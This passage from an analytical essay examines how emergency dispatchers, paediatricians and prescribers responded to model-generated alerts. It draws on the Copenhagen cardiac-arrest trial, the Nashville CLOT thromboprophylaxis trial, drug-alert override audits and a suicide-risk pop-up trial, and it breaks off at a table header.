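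The recognition rate had much less room to improve. In an earlier study of recorded calls, the researchers had found that the model recognised about 10 percentage points more arrests than dispatchers did, and they calculated that 712 calls would be enough to detect a gain of that size. But that difference was measured across all arrests, while the trial analysed only those that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without help, so a 10-point gain was impossible.

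Arrests that the model flags are also easier than average for dispatchers to recognise, because the words that trigger the alert also make a person suspicious. Zicari and colleagues report that the dispatchers and the system missed the same patients, though the system missed fewer. Over all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the processed calls, the dispatchers' sensitivity was 77.5% and the model's was 85.0%. If these figures use the same definition of recognition as the trial's main result, dispatchers recognised about 57% of the 456 arrests outside the main analysis. The model missed roughly 170 of those, so no alert could have helped with them.

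The trial therefore does not show that the alerts were useless. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts in the table, runs from 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better, where the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. If the true gain is the observed 2.6 points, a trial with the statistical power the researchers wanted would need about 2,900 arrests in each group, which would take nearly 12 years at this trial's rate.

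The same dispatchers also handled both kinds of call, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better when none appeared. According to the registration, as copied by Syfrah, one aim of the study was to separate the effect of the alerts from that of dispatchers' increased focus on arrests. Comparing calls with shown and hidden alerts cannot measure the effect of increased focus, because everyone knew about the project. *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems* reports that dispatchers recognised 72.5% of arrests in the earlier study. The rise to 77.5% is consistent with increased focus, but much else may have changed since 2014, when the earlier calls took place.

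### Why most alerts were false

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were true, because cardiac arrests are rare. Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 (0.66%) concerned an arrest. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, the model flags about 944 of these. It correctly leaves 97.4% of the other 167,939 calls unflagged, but the remaining 2.6% produce about 4,366 false alerts, so about 944 of 5,310 alerts are true. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, because they wrongly suspected one in only 0.4% of the calls that did not concern an arrest.

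The 17.8% figure overstates how often an alert was right when it contradicted the dispatcher, because most true alerts concerned arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. This is clearest in the group whose alerts were hidden, since those alerts could not influence the dispatchers' judgement. In that group, dispatchers failed to recognise 32 of the flagged arrests that the trial analysed, and the model produced 2,161 false alerts. The dispatchers' own accuracy implies that they wrongly suspected an arrest in about 680 of all the processed calls, so they can have agreed with only a few hundred of those false alerts. Roughly 2% of the alerts that still contradicted the dispatcher at the end of the call were therefore true.

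A dispatcher who ignored such an alert would be right about 49 times in 50. Whether ignoring it is reasonable depends on what she did first, since a 2% chance of an arrest easily justifies repeating two questions. If the caller then says that the patient is talking, she can reasonably dismiss the alert. An answer that he is "breathing normally" is less reassuring, because lay people can mistake agonal breathing for normal breathing and will repeat the mistake when asked again. Blomberg and colleagues do not report whether dispatchers repeated the questions, so their results do not distinguish careful dismissals from careless ones.

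### The price of full compliance

Blomberg and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 that they missed with alerts shown and 32 with alerts hidden. Of the 4,283 false alerts in the two groups, 2,764 were for calls that received a full response anyway. The other 1,519 calls would have received one needlessly, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

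Obeying every alert would mean about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised (1,519 ÷ 54). By the threshold rule, this is worthwhile if the benefit of recognising a missed arrest is more than 28 times the harm of a needless response.

A needless response does little harm when there are ambulances to spare. The caller may start compressions on someone whose heart is beating, which can break ribs, but the patient will probably protest soon. Delaying help for another patient is more serious. Suppose that recognition over the phone raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. (This figure is invented, but it is unlikely to be far too low, since overall survival is generally below 10%.) The 54 extra recognitions would then save two or three people, with about 560 extra responses for each person saved. Full compliance would save lives overall unless more than one in 560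 of these extra responses led to a death elsewhere. The extra load is about three responses a day in a region of 1.8 million people. That seems acceptable when there are ambulances to spare but doubtful at the busiest hours.

The ratio of 28 is uncertain. Some patients collapsed during the call or after it, so an earlier alert could not always have led to earlier CPR. Even when dispatchers recognised an arrest, they started CPR instructions in only about 70% of cases. The calculation may also underestimate the resources needed to respond to every alert. Dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in only about 680 calls, so most of the 2,764 false alerts that had supposedly received a full response must have received it for some other emergency, or received an ambulance without the physician. If the physician was not sent, full compliance would have tied up many more physicians than the count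 of ambulances suggests. However, the calculation also omits a benefit, the 20 seconds that dispatchers could have saved in arrests they did recognise.

Zicari and colleagues consider requiring dispatchers to obey the alerts. They argue that a patient in cardiac arrest is harmed equally whether a dispatcher wrongly ignores a correct alert or drops her own correct suspicion because the system gives no alert. Since the model is more sensitive than the dispatchers, they expect more deaths if dispatchers may ignore it. Here they count only the patients in arrest, although elsewhere in the paper they recognise that false alarms take ambulances from others. They also found no justification for the developers' balance between sensitivity and specificity. If the developers could halve the false alerts without losing any true ones, 30% of alerts would be true, and obeying them would divert about half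 as many ambulances unnecessarily.

The trial provides little evidence about automation bias. The researchers could have measured it by comparing how often dispatchers sent a full response in the 2,122 calls where they saw a false alert and the 2,161 where the false alert was not shown. But they excluded these calls from the main analysis and published no such comparison.

### Why dispatchers ignored alerts

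Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has investigated the dispatchers' reasons for responding as they did, though she thinks poor training and distrust probably played a part. Distrust is therefore an inference from the result. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, also suspect distrust, citing the many false alerts and the system's failure to indicate which part of the conversation had triggered an alert, which left dispatchers no easy way to judge it. But their claim that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts goes beyond the evidence. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 296 of the 318 calls in which they saw a true alert, and they would probably have recognised most of those arrests without it.

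Zicari and colleagues also suggest alert fatigue as an explanation. Fatigue from the sheer number of alerts is unlikely, because about 65 dispatchers shared the 2,581 alerts over 16 months, which is roughly 40 each, or five every two months. But about 33 of those 40 were false, so a dispatcher could still have learned that the alerts were usually wrong.

Dispatchers would also have learned more about the system's mistakes than about their own. They can often recognise a false alert during the call, for instance when they hear the patient talking. Zicari and colleagues found no structured way for ambulance crews to report back to dispatchers, so a dispatcher who dismisses a correct alert may never find out. This imbalance could make dispatchers lose confidence in the system, as Dietvorst and colleagues found people did after watching a model err.

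### Later work on AI in emergency dispatch

Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared. Zicari's team of philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists then assessed whether it was trustworthy. They confirmed the trial's findings from an anonymised dataset but could not inspect the proprietary model. Blomberg and Christensen co-wrote the paper, which describes the work as a self-assessment carried out jointly with independent experts, so it was only partly an outside review.

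*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies, found by searching six databases for work published from January 2021 to August 2026. Only two were randomised trials. One is the Copenhagen trial, which Lee and colleagues rate as having "some concerns" about bias. The other, a Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues, gave dispatchers a risk score to help them choose which of several less urgent patients should get an ambulance first when ambulances were short. Dispatchers prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases with the score, compared with 62.5% without it (P = .047). Lee and colleagues rate the Swedish trial's risk of bias as high, so it is weak evidence that dispatch scores help. Its task was also easier to fit into existing work, because a dispatcher ranking waiting patients can use a score without first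 accepting that she has missed an emergency.

The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) announced that Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen technology, would try it in four other European cities that year. The review includes no randomised results from those cities and no other later randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, though its search left out project reports. It does include a retrospective Swedish evaluation by Byrsell and colleagues, in which a model recognised 86% of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. Like the Danish research, this evaluation found that software can be faster, but it did not test whether dispatchers would act on the alerts. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) analysed the errors of the Danish group's own model. According to Lee and colleagues,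 the model tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier, though most of these would mislead a dispatcher too.

Sweden has also tried to improve the dispatchers' routine. In slides on cardiac-arrest calls, Byrsell (2024) reports that dispatchers did better on five of six American Heart Association goals after training and a new decision-support system were introduced. Because this was a comparison with an earlier period, it cannot separate the effects of the training, the system and other changes over the same years. Still, Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given their own dispatchers more training.

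Discretion also matters after a cardiac arrest is recognised. Dispatchers in Copenhagen's region can alert volunteers who live near the patient, but they did so in only 57% of eligible cases, according to *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026). The findings have since led to changes meant to make these alerts more consistent. *From manual routines to life-saving automation* (Fredman and Byrsell) describes how Sweden's emergency operator has gone further and automated some routine tasks. Such automation avoids the problem of dismissed alerts only in tasks that require no judgement about the patient, which excludes recognising an arrest from a caller's description.

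## Blood-clot warnings at a children's hospital in Nashville

Researchers at a children's hospital in Nashville asked doctors why they were turning down advice based on a risk estimate, and recorded the answers. No study has asked Copenhagen's dispatchers why they ignored alerts. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) describes the Nashville trial, known as CLOT (Children's Likelihood of Thrombosis). Doctors followed about a quarter of the recommendations, and the intervention group had no fewer blood clots than the control group. The trial's figures show that refusals can account for only a small part of this result, although Walker and colleagues think they are the main reason.

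Clots in the veins are rare in children but serious. Treatment is typically injections twice a day for about three months, and some children have pain and swelling for years, according to Vanderbilt Health, the hospital's website for physicians. Low doses of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, can prevent clots but can also cause bleeding.

### How the advice reached the doctors

The model is an equation with 11 variables, and a program takes their values from the child's medical record. Healio's *AI model could help identify children at higher risk for blood clots* (2024) reports that an earlier clot multiplies the odds of a new one by 8.6, and that a central line, a tube left in a large vein, multiplies them by 4.9. The program estimated each child's risk on admission and every day afterwards. Between November 2020 and January 2022, the program also assigned children at random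 to the intervention or to usual care. The main analysis covers 17,427 hospitalisations.

When the risk score of a child in the intervention group reached 2.5%, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) on the research team was to read the child's record. If she saw no reason against an anticoagulant, she recommended one to the child's doctors by phone or in person. The doctors never saw the score, but she would discuss what had raised the risk if they asked.

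A doctor who refused was therefore rejecting a specialist colleague's advice, so distrust of an algorithm does not necessarily explain the refusals. Some doctors may have known that a program had picked out the child and trusted the advice less for that reason. To test this, the researchers would have had to give some doctors the same advice without using a model, much as Logg and colleagues varied the supposed source of a weight estimate.

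The trial included a haematologist because paediatricians had asked for one. The trial's protocol, *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2022), reports their warning that doctors would not act on an on-screen alert without consulting haematology first. Walker later told Healio that the results did not bear out this preference for a person, but no group in the trial received on-screen alerts, so the trial could not compare the two approaches. Studies in adults suggest a modest advantage for contacting doctors directly. *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism* (Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues, 2025) cites three in which doctors responded to electronic clot alerts 30–38% of the time, and a follow-on study in which paging the doctor led to treatment for 46% of patients.

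### Where the clots occurred

There were 77 clots in the 8,717 intervention hospitalisations and 58 in the 8,710 control hospitalisations. The difference could be due to chance (P = .10), and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 fewer clots per 1,000 children to 4.8 more. Walker and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall of about 4 clots per 1,000.

In the intervention group, 974 hospitalisations reached the 2.5% threshold, but the haematologists reviewed only 490 of them. They ruled out treatment in 203, for instance because the baby was very premature or the child was about to have major surgery, and recommended it in the other 287. The doctors started treatment in 74 of those 287 (25.8%). The table breaks down the group's clots by these categories. Its first two rows were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

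| Intervention group | Hospitalisations | Clots | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk never reached 2.5% | 7,743 | 6 | 0.1% |
| Risk reached 2.5%, no treatment recommended | 687 | 55 | 8.0% |
| Treatment recommended, doctors refused | 213 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Treatment recommended, doctors started it | 74 | 7 | 9.5% |

If the doctors had accepted every recommendation and the drug had prevented all nine clots in the third row, the intervention group would still have had 68 clots, against 58 in the control group. That comparison is not decisive, because the control group may have had fewer clots by chance. But regardless of the control group, preventing those nine clots would have reduced the intervention group's total by only 12%, and the trial was designed to detect a 40% reduction.

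Anticoagulants also don't prevent every clot. Mittman and Rothberg (2026), in *Estimated impact of model‐guided venous thromboembolism prophylaxis versus real‐world practice*, cite adult trials in which preventive doses reduced clots by 27–52%. At those rates, between two and five of the nine clots would have been prevented if clinicians had accepted every recommendation.

Most of the clots were in the second row, among children whose doctors received no recommendation. That row includes the 484 hospitalisations that nobody reviewed. Walker and colleagues explain that reviews stopped at weekends and on holidays, but that seems too little to account for half of the flagged children, since one flagged on Saturday and still in hospital on Monday should have been reviewed then. Treatment would have been unsafe for some of the 687, and some may have had their clot before anyone could act. Even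 so, gaps in review and limits on who could safely have the drug kept it from far more of the children who developed clots than refusals did.

Children whose doctors followed the advice had a higher rate of clots than those whose doctors refused it, but this does not mean that the drug caused the clots, because the treated children also had higher predicted risks. Their median peak risk was 9.0%, against 7.9%, which suggests that doctors tended to accept the advice for sicker children. After adjusting for predicted risk, Walker and colleagues found no significant difference among these two groups and the controls. The adjusted odds ratio for treated children compared with controls was 1.58, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 3.50, so the drug could have prevented a good many clots or none.

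Walker and colleagues consider other explanations. The doses may have been too low, in which case accepting more recommendations would not have helped. Doctors who declined the drug may also have taken other precautions, such as removing a central line sooner or getting the child out of bed.

### The reasons for refusing

The first four reasons below come from the trial paper, and the last from Walker's later interviews.

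| Reason given | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The child was about to go home | The time of discharge |
| The central line would probably come out within 24 hours | The time of its removal |
| A consulting subspecialist had declined | The consultation note, which should also give the subspecialist's reason |
| The drug might cause bleeding | Platelet count, kidney function, earlier bleeding and planned procedures |
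| The child was not at high risk, or did not need the drug | The share of such children who later had a clot |

The first two reasons are the easiest to check. Discharge within 24 hours was also one of the haematologists' grounds for not recommending treatment, so a doctor whose patient went home the next day had refused for a reason the researchers accepted. If the child was still there a week later, the doctor had either misjudged the discharge date or rationalised the refusal. The researchers planned from the start to record reasons, but their paper does not describe comparing them with discharge or line-removal times. Auditors have made this kind of comparison for the reasons prescribers type when they override drug alerts.

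Fear of bleeding is harder to assess because the haematologist had already checked the record for signs of bleeding. A team that still feared it either knew something that the record did not show or gave the same risk more weight. Walker told Healio that people overestimate the danger. In the trial, three of the 74 treated children had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding. That is reassuring, but even if the true rate of major bleeding were 2%, a group this small would have no cases more than one time in five. Walker and colleagues also cite earlier studies as evidence that serious bleeding is unlikely in suitable patients.

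Doctors who said that a child was not at high risk may not have disagreed with the model. In the control group, 50 of the 932 children who reached the threshold (5.4%) had a clot, and a doctor could accept that figure without calling the risk high. Walker told Healio that people "disagreed with the model based on their own judgement", but they had not seen the model's estimate, and she does not report asking them for their own.

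Some refusals had nothing to do with the individual child. Walker told Vanderbilt Health that some services were very supportive, while others said, "We are never going to follow your recommendations." If a doctor on one of the opposed services later mentioned that a central line was about to come out, that was probably not the reason for the refusal. According to Healio, teams that had seen more clots were more willing to accept the recommendations. Memorable cases might have biased them, but their patients may also have been at higher risk.

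Walker's accounts differ on which reason was most common. Vanderbilt Health reports that most often doctors believed the child did not need treatment, while Healio lists fear of bleeding among the main reasons. A hospital that wants more doctors to accept such advice needs to know which reason was more common, because evidence about bleeding will not persuade a doctor who thinks the child is in no danger of a clot.

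### Whether refusing was reasonable

After 204 of the 213 refusals, the child developed no clot in hospital. These count as correct dismissals in the four-outcome table, but clots are so rare that almost any refusal would. The count may also make the doctors look more accurate than they were, since a child who went home the next day had little time to develop a clot that the trial would record.

For a preventive drug, the threshold rule has to allow for the drug's limited effect. If 4.2% of children like these develop a clot and the drug prevents 27–52% of clots, as it does in adults, doctors would have to treat between 46 and 88 children to prevent one clot. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the drug causes serious bleeding, which the trial was too small to establish.

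Later guidance partly supports the doctors. In *ASH ISTH 2026 guidelines for Anticoagulant Prophylaxis of Pediatric Patients at Risk*, Betensky, Azzam and colleagues (2026) suggest not giving preventive anticoagulants to hospitalised children in general, or to those who are critically ill, injured or having non-cardiac surgery. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and allow exceptions, such as some children on a ventilator. Betensky also pointed out, in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Marisol Betensky, MD, explains flexible pediatric VTE prophylaxis* (2026), that a central line greatly raises a child's relative risk, but the absolute risk often stays low. She treats the recommendations as flexible defaults. A doctor who usually withholds the drug is following that advice, but a service that refuses it for every child overlooks the exceptions, who are the children a model like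 Nashville's is meant to find.

Other specialists think doctors are too cautious about giving anticoagulants. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Anticoagulants Lower Blood Clot Risk in Critically Ill Adolescents* (2026), the intensive-care physician Anthony Sochet describes his team's comparison of 163 critically ill adolescents who had clots with 975 who did not. The team found that anticoagulants were associated with a lower risk of clots at every level of predicted risk. But doctors had chosen whom to treat, so the study has the same weakness as the Nashville comparison between children who were treated and those who were refused treatment. Sochet wants more trials.

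### The hospital's account and the press

The press release from Vanderbilt University Medical Center says that treatment teams received the risk scores and that no child who took the drug on the researchers' advice had bleeding complications. TechTarget repeated both statements, but the trial paper contradicts them. A reader who believes the first will naturally take the refusals for distrust of an algorithm. The release also says that, according to the researchers, the trial confirmed the tool's "safety and effectiveness", although the tool did not reduce clots.

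Healio swaps the two groups' clot rates, which makes the intervention look slightly beneficial. It also reports that the researchers reviewed every high-risk case in the intervention group, but about half went unreviewed. Neither the press release nor the Vanderbilt Health article mentions the unreviewed cases.

The model ranked children by clot risk fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.80, down from 0.90 when the researchers first validated it. But nearly 95% of the control children it flagged had no clot. *VUMC researchers create model to predict pediatric patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an accurate model and reluctant physicians, but given those false alarms, the physicians' reluctance does not show that they misunderstood an accurate prediction.

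### What following a model might achieve in adults

Doctors treating adults usually err in the other direction. Mittman and Rothberg studied 46,025 adults admitted to ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals, of whom 62% received a preventive anticoagulant. Doctors gave it to more than half of the patients at low risk of a clot, withheld it from more than a fifth of those at high risk, and took almost no account of the risk of bleeding.

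Mittman and Rothberg then estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed a model. For each patient, they took the predicted risks of a clot and of a major bleed. If the strategy called for treatment, they reduced the clot risk by 52% and raised the bleed risk by 37%. They added up the risks to get the expected number of events.

| Strategy | Patients treated | Clots per 1,000 | Major bleeds per 1,000 | Total events |
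|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 62% | 7.79 | 6.52 | 659 |
| Cleveland models, balancing both risks | 28% | 8.45 | 5.84 | 658 |
| Padua and IMPROVE, two widely used scores | 17% | 10.52 | 5.53 | 739 |

The Cleveland models would have spared more than half of the treated patients their injections, with about 30 more clots and about 31 fewer major bleeds. That is a good trade if a clot and a bleed are equally harmful, as the calculation assumes. The balanced strategy also had fewer events than actual practice when Mittman and Rothberg tried other values for the drug's effects. The older scores had more events than actual practice in three of the four scenarios, so following a model does not in itself improve outcomes. *Right-Sizing Thromboprophylaxis in Medical Inpatients*, a commentary, cites a head-to-head comparison in which every existing clot model predicted poorly.

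The method also favours the Cleveland models because it uses their own predictions to score both the models and the doctors. If a doctor withheld the drug because of something the models did not include, her decision counts as an error even if she was right. Rothberg also helped to develop the models.

The estimate also assumes that doctors would do whatever the model recommended. Gunaratne and colleagues, also at the Cleveland Clinic, observed what doctors did when the admission form displayed a patient's clot risk before they ordered treatment. The doctors treated 96% of high-risk patients but also 37% of low-risk ones. They seem to have readily accepted advice to treat, which was their habit anyway, and often resisted advice not to. Nashville's paediatricians, who seldom used the drug, seem instead to have resisted advice to start it. If doctors responded to the balanced strategy in the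 same proportions as at the Cleveland Clinic, they would treat roughly 53% of patients instead of 28%, and most of the saving would disappear.

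## Pop-up alerts for prescribing and for suicide risk

The doctors in Nashville told a colleague why they were refusing anticoagulants, but the trial paper does not describe anyone checking those reasons against the children's records. Prescribing software collects far more reasons, because many systems prompt prescribers for one each time they override a warning. Several research teams have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were sensible, and a few have also checked whether the stated reasons were true.

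### How a drug alert fires

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the software in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a prescriber ordered a drug, the program compared it with the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 rules on pairs of drugs that interact. If the interaction could be fatal, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, an alert interrupted the prescriber, who could cancel the order or override the warning. For lesser interactions, a message appeared on the screen without interrupting the prescriber.

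Suppose a patient takes amlodipine for blood pressure and his doctor adds simvastatin for cholesterol, one of the pairs that most often set off an alert in the study. The alert names the interaction, often suggests what to do and links to a reference article. To override it, the doctor has to pick a reason from a menu: she will monitor the patient as recommended, she will adjust the dose as recommended, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or "other". If she picks "other", she can type an explanation or leave the box empty.

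*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) describes intensive care units where staff could override an alert either without explanation or by choosing one of six stock reasons, to which they could not add a comment.

### How often prescribers override

Prescribers override about four in five drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55% to 96%. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, but older published work also found that overrides were common. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies of all kinds of drug alert and found rates from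 46% to 96%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), observers watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

These rates are less exact than they look. A doctor may withdraw an order when the alert appears and enter it again later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many did so, and its researchers therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Studies that don't check for repeat orders will undercount overrides. Software can also overcount them. If a doctor chooses "will monitor as recommended" and then orders the blood test, the software logs an override, even though the doctor has done at least part of what the alert advised. Reviews also introduce errors. Poly and colleagues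 list the override rate in Slight's study as 53.4%, but it was 60.2%. The lower figure is the share of audited overrides that involved the ten most common kinds of interaction.

### Overrides checked against patient records

Auditors usually judge whether an override was appropriate by checking the patient's chart against criteria they draw up from guidelines and the experience of a group of doctors and pharmacists. The table gives the lowest and highest figures that Poly and colleagues found for each type of alert.

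| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study by Nanji and colleagues of 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Prescribers overrode roughly half of the alerts, and auditors judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. That share ranged from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts.

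Clinicians are usually right to override allergy alerts because allergy lists are full of errors. In the intensive care units, one patient's entry for heparin also covered the saline it came in, which triggered an alert for potassium chloride in saline. Another patient's bad reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert for the heart drug amiodarone.

Kidney alerts have a worse record in outpatient care. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers examined 289 overrides by 35 prescribers and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had temporarily dipped just below the limit for the drug.

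Differences between prescribers can hardly explain why the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0 to 95%. Much of the variation probably comes from the criteria. "Inaccurate warning" counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare, and judged none of its 15 interaction overrides appropriate. By the threshold rule, a drug the patient needs may be worth a rare harm, so this result may reflect the criterion more than the doctors' decisions. Two reviewers agreed closely in most of these audits, but this doesn't show that the criteria were sound, because reviewers would also agree closely if they both applied a rule that was too strict.

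The audits also confirm that an override rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. In an intensive-care study included by Poly and colleagues, staff overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but 14.3% of those overrides were appropriate.

### Whether the typed reason was true

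Slight and colleagues checked whether the reasons prescribers gave for overriding drug interaction alerts were true. Among prescribers who had received at least 20 of these alerts, they took the 62 with the highest override rates and picked eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. A physician and a pharmacist judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination was too risky, for example because it could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. For the remaining 338, a pharmacist searched the patient's record for evidence of the stated reason. The reason "will monitor" counted as true if the prescriber had ordered the relevant test in time, which meant within three days for methotrexate and three weeks for warfarin.

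| Reason selected | Overrides checked | Supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) |

The reasons doctors gave about a patient's past were mostly true, but doctors often didn't do what they said they would do. (The paper's abstract reads as if none of the 78 claims that the patient had tolerated the drugs had evidence, but the results show that only 15 lacked it.) The test for the last row was easier, because the reviewer only had to find a plausible reason in the notes. Even so, in 47 of those 80 cases the patient had been on both drugs before, and the doctor could have said so with one click.

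The 78 unkept promises to monitor count as rationalising explanations, because the drugs were safe only if the blood tests were done. But many of the prescribers may have intended to monitor and then forgotten, and some patients may have had the test at a clinic outside the system. The sample also consists of the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so 36% is probably a low estimate for prescribers in general. Staff physicians followed through on 67 of 143 overrides and nurses on 49 of 59, but the sample included only nine nurses, and they may have prescribed different drugs.

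In the first check, 68% of overrides passed, but that share depends partly on what prescribers typed. By subtraction, about 146 of the 158 rejected overrides came with a promise to monitor or adjust the dose, and only about 12 came with any other reason. The reviewers seem to have sent most records with other reasons straight to the chart review. Passing both checks is a better measure of a sound decision, and 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) passed both.

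An override reason that few people choose may be more informative. In the intensive care units, staff chose "inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and only 22 of the 493 staff who overrode alerts used it. The researchers took this as a sign that those staff chose it deliberately. They audited 93 of these overrides and judged 61 appropriate, including 40 of the 48 that concerned allergies.

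None of these audits can show what caused an override. A doctor may decide to go ahead, then pick a true reason such as "already tolerated" only to get past the alert. Interviews suggest that this is common. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. One said that nobody had explained how to respond to the alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense". Another used to select "advice ignored" without really understanding why. Junior doctors also often enter prescriptions that a senior colleague has already decided on, so the person giving the reason may not have made the decision.

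### Overload and learned disregard

Researchers use "alert fatigue" to mean two things. One is overload, in which a clinician has too much to take in at once and may miss any alert. The other is learned disregard, in which a clinician stops reading an alert because she has seen it often and seldom found it useful. Strictly speaking, only learned disregard is a response to false or irrelevant alerts, since overload could occur even if every alert were right.

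Overload and learned disregard should produce different patterns of overrides. Overload should make clinicians override all kinds of alerts more often on busy shifts and less often after a rest. Learned disregard should make them more likely to override a particular alert each time it repeats, even on quiet days, but leave them attentive to alerts they have not seen before.

The Australian doctors described both fatigue and habituation. One said that her fatigue came in waves, when the hospital was busy and tasks had piled up. Others recognised an alert by its title or layout and closed it before reading the rest. One doctor said that changing an alert's colour did not help for long, because he stopped paying attention after seeing it 20 times in a day. Some became careful again after making a mistake, but only for a while. The number of alerts bothered them mainly when the alerts were repetitive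 or irrelevant, or when several came at once. They also learned how to respond to alerts by watching colleagues complain about them and click through them.

Newton and colleagues argue from these accounts that override rates and response times are poor measures of fatigue when used alone. A doctor who closes an alert quickly may have stopped reading or may have recognised it correctly, while a slow response may reflect careful thought or difficulty with a badly written message. Several interviewees did not feel tired by the alerts they dismissed automatically, but were consistently tired by alerts that took effort to understand. Some alerts that they overrode quickly were still useful because they had prompted a moment's thought.

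The argument is convincing as far as the measures go, but self-reports also have limits. Doctors cannot report alerts they failed to notice, and the researchers had no usage logs to check against the doctors' accounts. A better test would use both self-reports and logs to track how individual doctors' responses to correct alerts change as false ones accumulate.

In the kidney-alert study, prescribers who triggered more alerts overrode a larger share of them. The 544 who had triggered 20 or fewer over three years overrode 70% on average, while the 40 who had triggered more overrode 90.5%. Prescribers may learn to disregard alerts after seeing many of them, but overriding could also lead to more alerts. A doctor who heeds an alert and changes the drug won't see it again for that patient, while one who overrides it may see it at every renewal. Doctors with many kidney patients may also have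 better reasons to override.

One set of alerts has kept its effect for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. The number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but prescribers accepted between 60% and 66% of them every year. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and 96% (912 of 949, by subtraction) for those who had not. Alert fatigue cannot easily explain a gap that wide. More likely, prescribers were reluctant to change a treatment already under way, or thought that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could go on taking it.

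Emergency staff accepted 72 of their 75 alerts, while doctors in family and internal medicine accepted fewer than half of theirs. If overload makes staff reject alerts, and emergency departments are more hectic, emergency staff should have accepted a smaller share. But their patients may have been less likely to have taken the drug before, which could explain some of the difference.

### The same suicide-risk score as a pop-up and as an icon

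To measure the effect of the interruption itself, researchers have to show the same information in two ways and randomly assign who gets which. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked patients about it.

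When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic data to estimate the patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays, which neurologists had helped to design. In the passive version, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's details, and the clinician could hover over them to open a window with more information and options for responding. In the interruptive version, the same window opened by itself.

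| | Pop-up | Passive display |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
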